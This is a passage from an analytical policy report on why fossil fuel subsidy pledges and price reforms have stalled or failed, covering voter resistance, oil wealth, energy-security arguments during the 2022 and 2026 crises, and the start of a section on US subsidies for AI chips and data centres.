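Phase-out plans are rarer still. The founders' plans were due by the end of 2025, but by the following April only the Netherlands had produced one, although a Climate Reality Project campaign page puts the number at two. The COFFIS Observatory, a watchdog run by civil society groups, found that the Dutch plan had no route to abolition for 87% of the country's subsidies, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fossil fuel subsidy phase-out stalls as states hide behind international coordination*.

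The Dutch inventory was serious work. In 2023, after months of protests by the activist group Extinction Rebellion, the climate minister had officials recalculate the country's fossil fuel subsidies. The total rose from €4.5 billion to between €39.7 billion and €46.4 billion. Domestic pressure led to the recalculation before COFFIS existed, and the Netherlands then promoted its method abroad.

Treaties partly explain the gap between that inventory and that plan. International agreements keep fuel for aviation and shipping largely untaxed, and the Dutch government estimated that such agreements protect half of all subsidies. The government also prefers to act through the European Union, where tax changes need the consent of all 27 members. But the Observatory calculates that the Netherlands could act alone to end about half of the subsidies that lack a route. Observatory spokesperson Marco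 Della Maggiore accuses governments of using international complexity to delay decisions at home.

Publishing a list can also be politically risky. Vance Culbert, who manages the coalition's secretariat, told Climate Home News that merely identifying a subsidy can set off protests. He also said that climate ministries make the promises at summits, while finance and industry ministries have to carry them out. The G20 had nearly the opposite problem, because finance ministries made the promise and environment ministries left it out of their climate plans.

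COFFIS members have carried out some reforms, but the coalition's own list of them needs the same caution as the G20's early reports. *Recent Fossil Fuel Subsidy Reforms*, published by COFFIS, lists Belgium's gradual removal of tax deductions for petrol and diesel company cars, dated 2025–2028. But the rules already treat cars bought from July 2023 less generously, and that date is five months before the coalition began, so Belgium had probably decided on the reform before the coalition existed.

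The coalition members' commitments do not amount to a standstill. During the 2026 oil shock, the Marshall Islands, which co-chairs the coalition, declared an economic emergency when fuel reached $8 a gallon and introduced temporary subsidies that its climate envoy said it could not afford. The Netherlands, New Zealand and France relied mainly on help for poorer households instead. Membership may have encouraged that restraint, but governments wary of fuel subsidies are also the most likely to join.

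The Glasgow Statement, another fossil fuel pledge, appears to have worked better. In 2021, 39 signatories promised to stop public finance for fossil fuel projects in other countries. Bronwen Tucker of Oil Change International told Clean Energy Wire that about three quarters of this support has ended, which leaves $6.1 billion a year. Italy broke the promise and the United States withdrew, but France, the United Kingdom and the European Investment Bank kept it. The promise covered one identifiable activity, carried out mostly by public banks and export agencies, and few voters at home would notice the change.

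### A binding agreement between four countries

The most precise fossil fuel subsidy rules so far are in the Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability (ACCTS), a trade treaty that Costa Rica, Iceland, New Zealand and Switzerland signed on 15 November 2024. IISD's *Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability* describes it as the first legally binding international agreement to prohibit specific fossil fuel subsidies. The treaty's definition of a subsidy follows the World Trade Organization's, so tax exemptions count.

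Members of the ACCTS agreement must end the subsidies that its rules cover and introduce no new ones, apart from those worth up to about $1.3 million a year. The agreement bans coal subsidies outright. Each country may list existing subsidies to keep, but it cannot widen them. The listed subsidies came to $83 million in total in 2023. The G20 had no arbitration process, but ACCTS members can go to arbitration if they disagree about compliance, as SECO's *ACCTS*, a Swiss government page, explains.

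Iceland and Switzerland use an alternative test based on the net price fuel users pay per tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the sum of carbon prices and some energy taxes, minus exemptions and subsidies. In a hypothetical example, a country that commits to at least $50 a tonne for petrol and taxes it at $60 could keep an exemption that lowers the average to $52, but not one that lowers it to $45. The test avoids arguments over whether each tax break is a subsidy, but it is easy to pass if the commitment is low. Iceland's figure for motor fuel is about $35 a tonne, less than half the $75 the IMF recommends for developed countries.

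The exceptions are wide. Many tax and royalty breaks for oil and gas production fall outside the rules, as do some subsidies for gas-fired electricity. Governments may also pay "time-limited" subsidies to secure their domestic electricity supply during the move to renewable energy, but the rules don't define how long that is. Fifteen years after Pittsburgh, four governments that wanted strict rules had agreed to a time limit as vague as the G20's "medium term". Further exceptions cover emergencies, social protection and most fuel for aviation, shipping and fishing. The four countries' fossil fuel subsidies came to $3.8 billion in 2023, about a third of one percent of the world total on IISD's measure, and many of them could survive under these exceptions.

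The agreement does not appear to be in force. New Zealand ratified it on 1 July 2025, but in August 2026 the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade still listed it as concluded but not in force. Switzerland is one of the countries holding it up. Its government sent the treaty to parliament in February 2025, and a parliamentary committee then asked for a public consultation, which opened in April 2026. The Swiss business federation, economiesuisse (2026), urged ratification in its reply that July. The Swiss farmers' union (SBV) complained in *Abkommen über Klimawandel, Handel und Nachhaltigkeit* (2026) that the government had not consulted anyone before going to parliament.

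## How far did voters keep fuel subsidies in place?

To keep the G20 pledge, a government usually had to raise fuel prices at home, where the people who paid them could protest, strike or vote. Fear of their reaction is the most familiar explanation for why fuel subsidies last, and it is partly right, since protests have made many governments cancel price rises. But in the countries with the largest subsidies, most reforms failed because the government left the new price unchanged while oil prices or inflation rose, until the subsidy was as large as before. It is harder to tell whether voters caused those failures too.

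### Why people notice the price of petrol

Drivers buy petrol regularly and see its price displayed beside the road. People buy milk and bread regularly too, but nobody advertises those prices around town "in 3-foot-tall letters", as the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi told Tasoff (2026) in *Are we missing the perfect opportunity to kick fossil fuels?* Fuel also affects the cost of moving nearly everything else, so even people without cars treat the pump price as a sign of how the cost of living is changing.

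The gain from a reform is much harder to see. If the imaginary country that spends $5 billion a year to sell petrol at $0.25 a litre below its supply cost has 50 million people, ending the subsidy would save $100 a person each year. A driver who buys 100 litres a month would pay $25 more every month, starting with the first. The $100 may come back as a better clinic or a smaller national debt, but only later, and only if the government spends the money well.

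In many countries people have good reason to doubt that it will. In Resources for the Future's *Understanding Fossil Fuel Subsidies around the World with Paasha Mahdavi*, a podcast interview, Mahdavi describes cheap fuel as part of a social contract in places where the government provides poor roads, schools and healthcare. The expectation is stronger in oil-producing countries, where people feel that the oil already belongs to them. Between 2006 and 2019, attempts to raise petrol prices led to protests in at least 24 countries, according to Mahdavi, Martinez-Alvarez and Ross (2022), in *Why Do Governments Tax or Subsidize Fossil Fuels?*

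The IMF concludes that fuel subsidies mostly help wealthier households, which burn more fuel. With a subsidy of $0.25 a litre, a household that uses 200 litres a month receives $50, while one that takes the bus gains only the reduction in its fares. Mahdavi adds that the urban poor lose the most, because they own no cars and breathe the exhaust. Some sellers of subsidised fuel also gain, including military elites who own filling stations in parts of the Middle East and North Africa.

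Subsidies that go mostly to better-off households can still be hard to abolish, because a poor household may receive a small share of the money and suffer badly when it stops, especially if it depends on kerosene. *The Determinants of Successful Energy Subsidy Reforms* (Gasim, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) uses news archives to list 400 reforms in 43 countries between 1995 and 2022, each of them a rise in a regulated energy price. Reforms that governments later reversed had raised the price of kerosene by 29% on average, against 12% for the reforms that stood. For petrol, the averages were much closer, at 29% and 23%. The paper comes from a Saudi think tank that advises the kingdom's energy sector, and the Saudi government has large fuel subsidies of its own.

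### How much a leader can change

If the public constrains governments tightly, it shouldn't matter much who is in charge. Martinez-Alvarez, Hazlett and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Political leadership has limited impact on fossil fuel taxes and subsidies*, using monthly petrol prices in 155 countries from January 1990 to June 2015. They estimated each country's net tax or net subsidy from the price gap and matched the estimates to 603 presidents, prime ministers and monarchs.

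A simple model in which each country has its own starting level and straight-line trend accounted for 87.4% of the variation in net taxes. Giving every leader's period in office a separate level and trend raised the figure to 92.8%. That improvement proves little by itself, because hundreds of extra lines would improve the fit even if leaders had no effect.

To find out how much improvement to expect from chance, the researchers ran a permutation test, in which they shuffled the order of the leaders' terms in every country 1,000 times and refitted the model each time. If a country's three leaders served four, eight and three years, for example, the true changes of leader came after years 4 and 12. Reordering the terms to eight, three and four would move the changes to years 8 and 11. In about 18% of the shuffles, the false dates accounted for petrol taxes at least as well as the true ones.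 Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance, so the test gave no good evidence that leaders mattered.

The two exceptions were presidential democracies, where the false dates did as well only 0.2% of the time, and a group of 19 "persistent subsidizers", where they did as well only 0.4% of the time. These 19 countries, which include Saudi Arabia, Iran, Nigeria and Ecuador, sold petrol below its supply cost for most of the period. All of them export oil, and their leaders set the pump price directly. Yet their long-run trend was no better than that of countries that usually taxed petrol.

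A leader's age, gender, education and politics made no clear difference either. Net petrol taxes fell by about one cent a litre per year under the nine leaders who had won the UN's highest environmental award and barely changed under the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Leaders who governed during financial crises made more extreme changes in both directions.

The test measures departures from a trend, so it would miss a leader who spent ten years refusing demands for cheaper petrol. It also can't identify what held leaders back, because angry motorists would produce the same result as anything else that changes slowly and affects every government in a country, such as its oil wealth.

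### How the reforms failed

The same researchers tracked 118 reforms in the 19 heavily subsidising countries. They counted any rise of at least 10% in the pump price within a month as a reform, and considered it failed once the net subsidy returned to its old level. By that measure, 62% of reforms failed within 12 months and 87% within five years. The average reform lasted 18 months.

The published survival rates make it possible to separate the causes behind these figures, which are easy to mistake for a record of governments giving in to protesters.

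| What ended the reform | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| The government put the price back | about 10% | 15% |
| Inflation or a weaker currency | about 12% | 25% |
| A higher world oil price | about 40% | 47% |
| All causes | 62% | 87% |

In April 1999, Iran's President Khatami raised the price of petrol from 200 to 350 rials a litre. The increase was large and contentious, and the government never reversed it, but the world oil price rose so quickly that within six months the subsidy was at least as large as before. Even with a stable oil price, a devaluation in 2002 would have cancelled the subsidy cut after 35 months.

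The researchers' definition of failure is harsh. Suppose petrol costs $0.70 a litre to supply, and the government raises the pump price from $0.45 to $0.55, which cuts the subsidy from $0.25 to $0.15. If the supply cost then rises to $0.80, the subsidy is $0.25 again, and the reform counts as a failure. But without the reform the subsidy would be $0.35, so the government is still saving $0.10 a litre. The 87% figure therefore shows that subsidies rarely stayed smaller, but not that the price rises were useless.

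Governments explicitly reversed their reforms in only about one failure in six, but that doesn't mean the public mattered only in those cases. A government that sets the pump price can raise it again when oil becomes more expensive, and fear of protest is an obvious reason not to. Leaders also choose when to attempt a reform, and many probably never try. The data don't include price rises that leaders considered but abandoned.

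Oil export income may also explain the inaction. All 19 countries export oil, so when the world price rises they give up income on fuel sold at home but earn more on fuel sold abroad. Their governments therefore face little financial pressure to raise the pump price just when the subsidy is growing fastest, even if the public would accept it. An uncapped tax exemption for AI also grows without a new decision, so it could outlast a promise to restrain it even if no voter cared about it.

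### The criticism and the reply

van den Bergh and Savin (2023), in *Political leadership, climate policy, and renewable energy*, objected to the study in a letter to the same journal. They argued that it "rests on feeble grounds" and that support for renewable energy, which the study had recommended, is less effective than a price on carbon.

In *Reply to van den Bergh and Savin*, Martinez-Alvarez, Hazlett and colleagues (2023) answered that their analysis ended in 2015 because later data did not exist. They saw no evidence that carbon pricing had worked better since then, and noted that many countries cut carbon taxes when energy prices rose in 2022. They said they had studied petrol because every government taxes or subsidises it, whereas only a small, self-selected group of countries belongs to a scheme like the European Union's carbon market. They also denied favouring renewables alone.

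They replied that the usual statistical worries about outliers and unevenly spread errors were irrelevant, because they had only compared how well true and shuffled dates fitted the data. This is a good defence of the permutation test, but it doesn't cover the results on leaders' personal traits and financial crises, which depend on ordinary regression coefficients. The dispute doesn't affect the 62% and 87% figures, which are simple counts.

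### More reforms that last less long

*Fossil fuel subsidy reforms have become more fragile* (Mahdavi, Ross and Simoni, 2025) extended the record to the end of 2023. It covered 21 oil and gas producers that accounted for 97% of the world's petrol subsidies between 2003 and 2015, according to *Fuel subsidy reforms misfire in most oil-producing countries*, a trade summary of the paper by Energyworth Online.

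As Mahdavi explained to Resources for the Future, they counted two types of reform, and only when the change reduced the subsidy. A price reform raises the fixed pump price by at least 10% in a month. A "fixity reform" replaces the fixed price with one that follows the market more closely.

Governments tried to cut fuel subsidies more often after 2015, but fewer of the cuts lasted. The average country made 0.24 reforms a year up to 2015 and 0.38 a year from 2016 to 2023. The share that lasted at least 12 months fell from 45% to 30%, and the share that lasted at least 36 months fell from 22% to 9%. Per 100 country-years, the number of reforms rose from 24 to 38, while the number that lasted at least three years fell from about five to about three.

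Oil prices probably explain part of this decline. Governments made more reforms in 2015 and 2016, when oil was cheap, than in any other years. Oil then became more expensive, with a spike in 2022. A reform fails when the subsidy returns to its old size, so a period that starts with cheap oil and ends with expensive oil will contain more failures even if governments behave as they did before.

IISD's *Why Now is the Best Time to Reform Fossil Fuel Subsidies* gives the common advice to reform subsidies while oil prices are low, when consumers will feel it least. That makes the change easier to introduce, but if the government only sets a higher fixed price, the next rise in oil prices will undo the reform. A price that follows the market avoids this problem, but by early 2025 fewer than half of the world's economies had fully deregulated fuel prices, according to the World Bank.

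Two details suggest that oil prices are not the whole explanation. First, fixity reforms also became shorter-lived. A fixed price can fall behind through neglect, but a government normally has to decide to abandon a market-linked one. Second, governments cancelled a third of the reforms outright, often after mass protests, compared with 15% within five years in the earlier study, although the countries and years differ. Direct public resistance therefore seems to have become a more common cause of failure.

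### Income and oil wealth

Mahdavi and colleagues' 2022 study used monthly petrol data from 157 countries from 2003 to 2015. It found that net fuel taxes did not vary with the strength of democratic institutions, after allowing for economic conditions. If voters protect subsidies through elections, democracies should handle fuel prices differently from autocracies. *Political constraints are frustrating fossil fuel tax and subsidy reforms*, a 2035 Initiative brief on the study, adds that reforms did not tend to follow elections or changes of leader.

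Fuel taxes depended on the same things as other taxes. Richer countries and more indebted governments tended to tax petrol more, and countries with a lot of oil and gas taxed it less or subsidised it. In July 2021 a litre of petrol cost $0.02 in Venezuela and $2.56 in Hong Kong. Income, debt and oil wealth change slowly, so taxes and subsidies did too. Net petrol taxes rose modestly in 73 countries and fell modestly in 63.

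The researchers' explanation is that governments want revenue, the public will pay only so much, and the balance between the two depends on local politics. On this view, the public matters even in countries without free elections. But oil wealth can keep petrol taxes low without public pressure, because a government that lives on oil revenue has less need to tax petrol. The study can't separate this effect from public resistance to paying, and the researchers make no strong claims about cause and effect.

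Others give political systems more weight. According to *Prioritize carbon pricing over fossil-fuel subsidy reform*, governments in undemocratic and partly democratic countries use cheap fuel to appease citizens or "buy votes", and deep reform in some of them may require a change of regime. Pump prices are low in many such countries, which fits this account, but many of them also export oil, which could also explain the low prices. Mahdavi and colleagues' comparison is the better test because it takes oil wealth into account.

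### Producers and institutions

Studies of pump prices in oil-exporting countries are likely to find public influence, because the public has the most to lose there. They are less suited to finding the influence of companies. Rich countries provide much of their support through tax breaks, including some for producers that drivers may never notice.

Droste, Chatterton and Skovgaard (2024), in *A political economy theory of fossil fuel subsidy reforms in OECD countries*, studied reforms in 35 rich countries between 2005 and 2020. Reform was easier where renewable energy had a larger share of the market. One explanation is that a large renewables industry weakens the political influence of fossil fuel companies. Another is that governments that favoured renewables also wanted to cut fossil fuel subsidies, in which case the size of the industry would not itself have made reform easier.

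Droste and colleagues also found that the quality of institutions affected whether reforms worked. Their results suggest that when a government was effective but did little to control corruption, reforms were associated with higher subsidies per person. A capable civil service can be as good at designing subsidies for favoured companies as at removing them. They therefore recommend shielding political decisions from groups that benefit from the subsidies, as well as supporting renewables.

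Consumers and producers can also strengthen each other's position. Droste and colleagues note that cheap fuel encourages people to buy vehicles and machinery that use a lot of it, which gives them a reason to oppose reform. In *From Lock-In to Phase-Out*, a dissertation on OECD governments, Drake (2025) calls this sort of entrenchment "carbon lock-in" and puts those countries' fossil fuel subsidies at around $100 billion a year.

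Voters and companies probably protect different subsidies. The evidence that the public resists subsidy cuts is strong for pump prices, especially in oil-exporting countries, but weak for a tax break on drilling, which can survive because the companies that benefit follow it closely and almost nobody else does.

### Protest, compensation and reforms that lasted

Unrest doesn't always stop a reform. Of the 400 price rises that Gasim and colleagues recorded, 142 led to social unrest and governments reversed 48. Even if all 48 reversals followed unrest, governments kept 94 of the 142 contested price rises, or about two thirds.

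In some countries the public had close to a veto. Nigeria raised energy prices 15 times, faced unrest on 13 occasions and backed down on six, including in 2012 after widespread protests. Kazakhstan's increase in the price of LPG in 2022 ended with a reversal, the government's resignation and a two-week state of emergency. Public opposition can also block fuel tax increases in rich countries. President Macron abandoned an increase in French petrol taxes in 2018 after the "gilets jaunes" protests.

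Mexico raised prices four times and faced unrest twice, but never reversed course. Mahdavi told Resources for the Future that Mexico had successfully removed its subsidies just before President López Obrador took office. He suggests that a president who can't stand for re-election may be willing to take an unpopular step at the end of a term, and the successor may then leave it in place. He presents this as speculation, and there are counterexamples, such as Ghana, where President Mills largely reversed the gradual reforms of his predecessor, John Kufuor. Mexico's success is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because Mahdavi and colleagues' 2022 paper lists it among the countries where governments had rolled back recent reforms, or inflation or a falling currency had cancelled them.

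Egypt raised prices 14 times with one episode of unrest and no reversals, but this may not mean that people accepted the rises, because they may have been afraid to protest. In the data, unrest was more common in countries with more civil freedom, and Uzbekistan raised prices 29 times without any. Egypt is also on the 2022 list of countries whose reforms did not last, probably because its currency lost value while the official price stayed the same.

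Cash payments may be the most useful tool a government has for making reforms last. About 40 of the 400 reforms came with compensation for households, and governments reversed none of them, compared with 13.4% of the rest. The difference in unrest was much smaller, with unrest following 31% of reforms with compensation and 36% of those without. Perhaps the money helped governments outlast the protests, or perhaps a state that can deliver cash to millions of households is strong enough to keep a reform in place without doing so. The sample can't show which explanation is right. Because none of the compensated reforms were reversed, the researchers had to leave compensation out of their statistical model of reversals.

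Ecuador has one of the worst records of keeping fuel price increases in place. It raised prices 11 times between 1995 and 2022, faced unrest seven times and reversed five of the increases, including one in 1999 when the government restored the old price after protests. Its 2025 diesel reform is therefore a hard test of whether such reforms can last. The government was willing to describe it at the WTO, which suggests the government had not abandoned the reform. But among the petrol reforms of 2016 to 2023 in Mahdavi, Ross and Simoni's data, only about three in ten of those that lasted one year also lasted three.

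## How far did energy-security arguments keep fuel subsidies in place?

Governments also defend cheap fuel on national security grounds. They argue that losing fuel supplies can cause a price shock that hurts households and industry, and that subsidies protect both by holding prices down or keeping domestic producers in business. This argument helps explain why subsidy spending jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and why governments turned to subsidies again in 2026, when war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz. It explains much less of their spending in ordinary years.

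### Losing supply

The danger to energy supplies is real. In 2025 about a fifth of the world's oil production passed through the Strait of Hormuz, as did almost a fifth of the trade in liquefied natural gas, according to the OECD's *Energy prices are spiking again* (2026). Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose by more than 70% between late February and the end of March 2026. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, still described the crisis as ongoing in December.

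But a petrol subsidy doesn't produce any petrol, and governments have other tools for dealing with a cut in supply, chiefly emergency stocks. Countries that account for 95% of the world's oil imports have laws requiring stocks of between 16 and 90 days' net imports, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026). Nearly 30 countries have adopted gas storage rules since 2022.

Oil stocks have limits too. In March 2026 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the most ever. If the world produces roughly 100 million barrels a day, the release would replace the strait's normal flow for about 20 days. After that, importers have to find other suppliers or use less fuel, and people have less reason to cut back if the government holds the price down.

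### Price shocks

At the height of the 2022 crisis, low-income households in advanced economies spent around a quarter of their income on energy, four percentage points more than in 2021. Middle-income households spent about 10%, an increase of less than two points. These figures come from the IEA's *How governments can best support consumers during this energy crisis* (2026), which covers consumer support during the Hormuz disruption. The OECD considers transport, petrochemicals and metals the most exposed industries, and small firms particularly vulnerable because they have less cash in reserve.

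Critics of fuel subsidies accept that price shocks do harm, but think cheap fuel is a poor remedy. EU countries spent about 2.5% of GDP on household support in 2022 and 2023, according to the IMF's *The 2026 Energy Shock* (2026). Fully compensating the poorest 40% of households would have cost 0.9% of GDP. When a government spends €100 to make road fuel cheaper for everyone, the richest fifth of households receive €34 and the poorest fifth €9.

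The best argument for a blanket subsidy is that it is easy to administer. A finance ministry can cut fuel tax overnight, but to send cash to the poor it has to know who they are and how to pay them. The OECD's *From energy shocks to stronger resilience* (2026) adds that broad measures spare politicians the difficult decision about who qualifies. The IISD guide *Managing Energy Price Crises* (Urazova, Kuehl and colleagues, 2026) concedes that some temporary fuel support may be necessary where welfare systems miss informal workers or homes off the grid. One of its writers, Vance Culbert, manages the COFFIS secretariat, so the concession comes from people who want these subsidies to end.

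### Whom cheap fuel protects

Whether a subsidy shields consumers from a shortage depends on how many governments pay one. Suppose a war leaves the world 5% short of oil. The price has to rise until buyers use 5% less. If every government then pays $10 towards each barrel, buyers again want more oil than there is, and the price rises another $10. Consumers pay what they would have paid without the subsidy, which goes to whoever still has oil to sell. A country that acts alone does protect its own drivers, though partly by outbidding other countries for fuel. In practice producers can pump a little more when prices rise, so the effect is less extreme. Urazova and colleagues make the milder claim that blanket subsidies raise consumption, push prices up further and run down stocks faster.

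The stronger objection is that subsidies make a country less secure over time. The TPI Centre argues that they slow the move to other energy sources and weaken the incentive to cut fuel imports. There is good evidence that diversifying helps. The IMF calculates that efficiency gains and renewables over the past five years reduced the cost of the 2026 shock to EU households by 12%. But over the same period, EU governments spent 2.5% of GDP on household support, much of it through lower energy prices. The subsidies may have slowed the shift to other energy sources, but they didn't stop it.

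Subsidies also use money that a government may need for the next crisis. Public debt across the OECD rose from an average of 73% of GDP in 2007 to 110% in 2022, and has since reached 113%. Energy support accounts for only a small part of that rise. The strain can be much greater in poorer importing countries, where the price of imported LPG rose by an average of 80% in March 2026 and many governments acted to hold it down. Indonesia moved from broad fuel subsidies to payments for poorer households in 2022 because the cost was straining its budget.

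Security arguments can therefore favour cutting fossil fuel use as well as subsidising it. The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, which Evans summarises, reports that many countries now treat electrification as a way to improve their security, but its main forecasts have changed little from the previous year's.

### After Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Published totals for the 2022 crisis range from $220 billion to $940 billion, mostly because they count different things. The IEA's account of consumer support puts grants, vouchers and tax reductions at about $940 billion worldwide, of which only 25% went to selected groups. The OECD counted announced measures in 41 countries and estimated their total at about $400 billion for 2022 and $405 billion for 2023, before subtracting any windfall taxes that helped pay for them. The lowest figure, $220 billion over the same two years, is also from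 the IEA. According to its full report, the agency used budget documents from ten countries to calculate what governments had actually paid, whereas its earlier tracking relied on announcements.

Among those ten, Britain spent the most on making energy affordable, at $61 billion over the two years, according to the IEA's *Government energy spending*. Germany spent $46 billion and Japan $45 billion. The German figure is well below IISD's $83 billion for 2023 alone because IISD counts all fossil fuel subsidies, while the IEA counts only what the federal budget paid out to make energy affordable.

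The schemes ended in different ways. Germany tied household support to contract energy prices, so payments shrank as those prices fell. Bulgaria covered 75% of small firms' electricity costs, but only for four consecutive months. France temporarily capped regulated gas prices, and its gas subsidies more than tripled in 2023 to $24.9 billion. Britain's cut in fuel duty had no such mechanism and proved hard to remove.

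### During the Hormuz disruption

Winston (2026) reports for S&P Global that, by 4 August 2026, more than 115 countries had responded to the crisis with energy saving, price support or longer-term changes. In the IEA's June count, published by Pew Research Center (2026), 55 countries had adjusted taxes and 23 had capped prices, while 58 had taken steps to save energy.

Some governments held down fuel prices while also restricting fuel use. South Korea capped refiners' wholesale prices for petrol and diesel, which encourages people to drive, and then restricted which days public employees could drive. The restriction saved an estimated 3,000 barrels a day, a tiny share of what the country uses. The government also gave cash to about 70% of the population.

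The table shows several of the 2026 measures that the OECD, the IEA, Urazova and colleagues and Clean Energy Wire describe.

| Country | Measure | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Fuel tax cut, starting at €0.05 a litre, after a rise of more than 30% in pre-tax prices within two months | Each cut lasts one month, and the law expires at the end of 2026 |
| Germany | Tax cut on petrol and diesel | After two months |
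| Norway | No road-use tax on petrol and diesel | September 2026 |
| Chile | About $107 a month for taxi, bus and school transport operators | After six months at most |
| New Zealand | NZ$50 a week more in tax credits for working families | March 2027, or sooner if petrol stays below NZ$3 a litre for four weeks |
| Türkiye | Tax reductions that absorb up to 75% of oil price rises | "Temporary", with no date listed |
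| Japan | Payments to wholesalers to keep petrol near 170 yen a litre | No date listed |

The IMF counted 125 support measures across the EU in March and April 2026 and estimated their average cost at 0.18% of GDP. That is far below the 2.5% of 2022 and 2023, but it covers measures from only the first two months of a crisis, and the IMF expected gas prices to rise only about a fifth as much as in 2022. According to Clean Energy Wire, European governments had committed almost €12 billion by June, 86% of which would increase the incentive to burn fossil fuels.

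Governments limited how long support would last more often than they targeted it. About two thirds of the measures in OECD countries by 9 April were one-off payments or had an explicit end date. Only a third were targeted at particular groups, and less than a third were both temporary and targeted, compared with about 36% at the same stage in 2022. The IEA found that 25% of price support worldwide was targeted, the same share as after the 2022 crisis.

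A government can extend a temporary measure, so an end date alone is weak evidence that support will stop. Austria's rule is stricter than most because officials must reassess the tax cut every month. The law expires this month while the crisis continues, so Austria must soon pass a new one or let the tax cut lapse.

International rules also allowed for the emergency. EU law normally restricts state aid, but on 29 April the European Commission adopted a temporary framework for it during the crisis, PubAffairs Bruxelles reports. A group of governments at the World Trade Organization instead issued guidelines under which fossil fuel support in a crisis should be transparent, targeted and temporary. Urazova and colleagues admit that few of the 2026 packages fully meet that standard.

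### Support for producers

According to IISD, consumer subsidies usually rise with fuel prices, while producer subsidies usually rise when prices fall, because companies ask for help when oil is cheap. The security argument for producer subsidies is that wells and refineries must stay open so that the country has its own fuel in the next crisis.

Domestic oil does not by itself shield motorists from a price shock, because producers sell it at the world price. It can help in a physical shortage if the government keeps it at home. Hungary banned exports of crude oil, petrol and diesel in 2026 with no expiry date, and Serbia extended a similar ban, according to Arab News' *Governments worldwide shield households from rising energy costs*. Each ban makes supply more secure at home but less secure for customers abroad. IISD objects that money for exploration and new fields supports projects that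 will produce for decades, long after any one emergency.

The wish for domestic fuel has not been enough to protect coal subsidies in the G7, even though several rich countries could mine coal at home. Coal support there has declined steadily since 2010, and in 2023 it was more than negligible only in Germany and the United States. The IEA reports a near-term return to domestic coal in some places, so security worries may yet reverse some of this decline.

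The United States is the clearest case of producer support growing without an emergency scheme. Its total fossil fuel subsidies barely changed during the 2022 crisis, but the share going to producers kept rising, mainly through state tax breaks, and reached 30% in 2023. IISD thinks worries about supply since the invasion of Ukraine help governments justify high subsidies. But state legislatures have other reasons to favour drillers, such as jobs and royalties, and it's impossible to tell from the subsidy figures which reason mattered.

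### Once prices fell

Worldwide, crises have not left fuel subsidies permanently higher, which suggests that emergency support does not usually outlive the emergency. Prices fell, governments ended most of their 2022 schemes, and by 2024 explicit subsidies had returned to their pre-pandemic share of GDP, as Black and colleagues found.

There were exceptions, mainly in rich countries. The OECD says some governments kept broad support in place well after prices had eased. British gas subsidies halved in 2023, from $35.5 billion to $17.8 billion, but were still twice their 2021 level.

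Security arguments explain only part of the spikes in fuel subsidies. Where governments fix fuel prices, subsidy spending rose in 2022 without anybody having to argue for it. European governments had to make new decisions, and most chose measures that are hard to defend as protection against a shortage. In spring 2026, more than 90% of EU countries took at least one step that held energy prices down, which makes scarce fuel run out faster. Their main concern was probably household bills, and the need for speed and weak administrative data favoured blanket measures. The threat to supply still mattered, because it caused the price rise and made the spending look like a response to an attack from outside.

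Energy security is an even weaker explanation for the subsidies that remain in ordinary years. Nearly all petrol subsidies have been in countries that produce oil and gas. Most of these countries have more oil than they need, so a hostile supplier can't easily cut them off, although some, such as Nigeria, have relied on imported petrol. Their subsidies have more to do with oil wealth and what citizens expect from it. The security case for a standing subsidy is strongest for support to producers, which makes up about 15% of explicit subsidies by the IMF's classification. Even if security arguments alone had kept all of that support in place, they would account for roughly $110 billion of the $725 billion in explicit subsidies in 2024.

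Energy-security arguments may have a larger lasting effect on the pledges. The TPI Centre notes that subsidy reform is losing political ground as governments give priority to energy and national security, and that after 2024 the G7 replaced its familiar promise with language about energy and geopolitical risk. The G7 made that change after the 2022 emergency had eased and before the strait closed.

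## Who subsidises AI chips, data centres and AI use, and how?

Most fossil fuel subsidies lower the price consumers pay, whereas public support for AI seems to go mainly to producers. The largest recorded sums go to chipmakers, through grants, tax credits, cheap loans and share purchases. Data centres get tax breaks, and some governments also help with the cost of using AI.

*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), traces the AI supply chain from chip factories through data centres, cloud platforms and AI models to users. Subsidy rates differ greatly along that chain. A chip factory in the United States can get almost half its cost back from the federal government, while federal tax relief on a data centre's servers is worth perhaps 3% of their price.

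### Grants and tax credits for chip factories

In the CHIPS Act of 2022, the US Congress provided $39 billion to attract chip factories and $11 billion for research. By mid-July 2026, the Department of Commerce, which runs the programme, had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By the end of April, the department had paid out only $13.1 billion.

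The gap exists because companies have to build before they get the money. Each company agrees to milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a level of production, and Commerce pays once the company proves it has completed one. A company that completes a milestone later than expected still gets paid, as long as it meets a contractual due date. If it hasn't completed the whole project by a final date, Commerce can demand its money back. By April, 11 companies had completed 24 milestones, and another 125 milestones were still in progress.

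Even the $13.1 billion overstates the programme's progress, because Intel received $7.9 billion of it under special terms. The other companies together had received about $5.2 billion, or 22%, of the roughly $23 billion that Commerce had awarded them.

For many factories, the tax credit is probably a larger subsidy than the grant. In 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% of what a company spends on chip production facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Samsung's grant for its Texas factories is about $4.7 billion, or 12.8% of an expected $37 billion investment. If the whole investment qualified for the credit at today's rate, Samsung would get another $13 billion, and the government would be paying for almost half the project.

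The credit also has no fixed budget. The OECD cites an estimated cost of $24.3 billion over ten years, but that was at the 25% rate. With the same investment, the 35% rate would bring the cost to $34 billion, and every extra factory raises it further. Only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026 qualify, so companies have a strong reason to start building this month. Even if Congress doesn't extend the deadline, the treasury will keep paying for those factories for years after it.

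In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that a grant of 4% or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate than the shares his predecessors had agreed. Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC brought their grants below that share by promising to spend more on their projects, though TSMC had made its promise before Lutnick spoke. Neither gave up any of its grant, and Micron received another $275 million. A government that judged its restraint by this ratio could report a large cut while paying out more. As of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no factory award that Commerce had publicly withdrawn or reduced.

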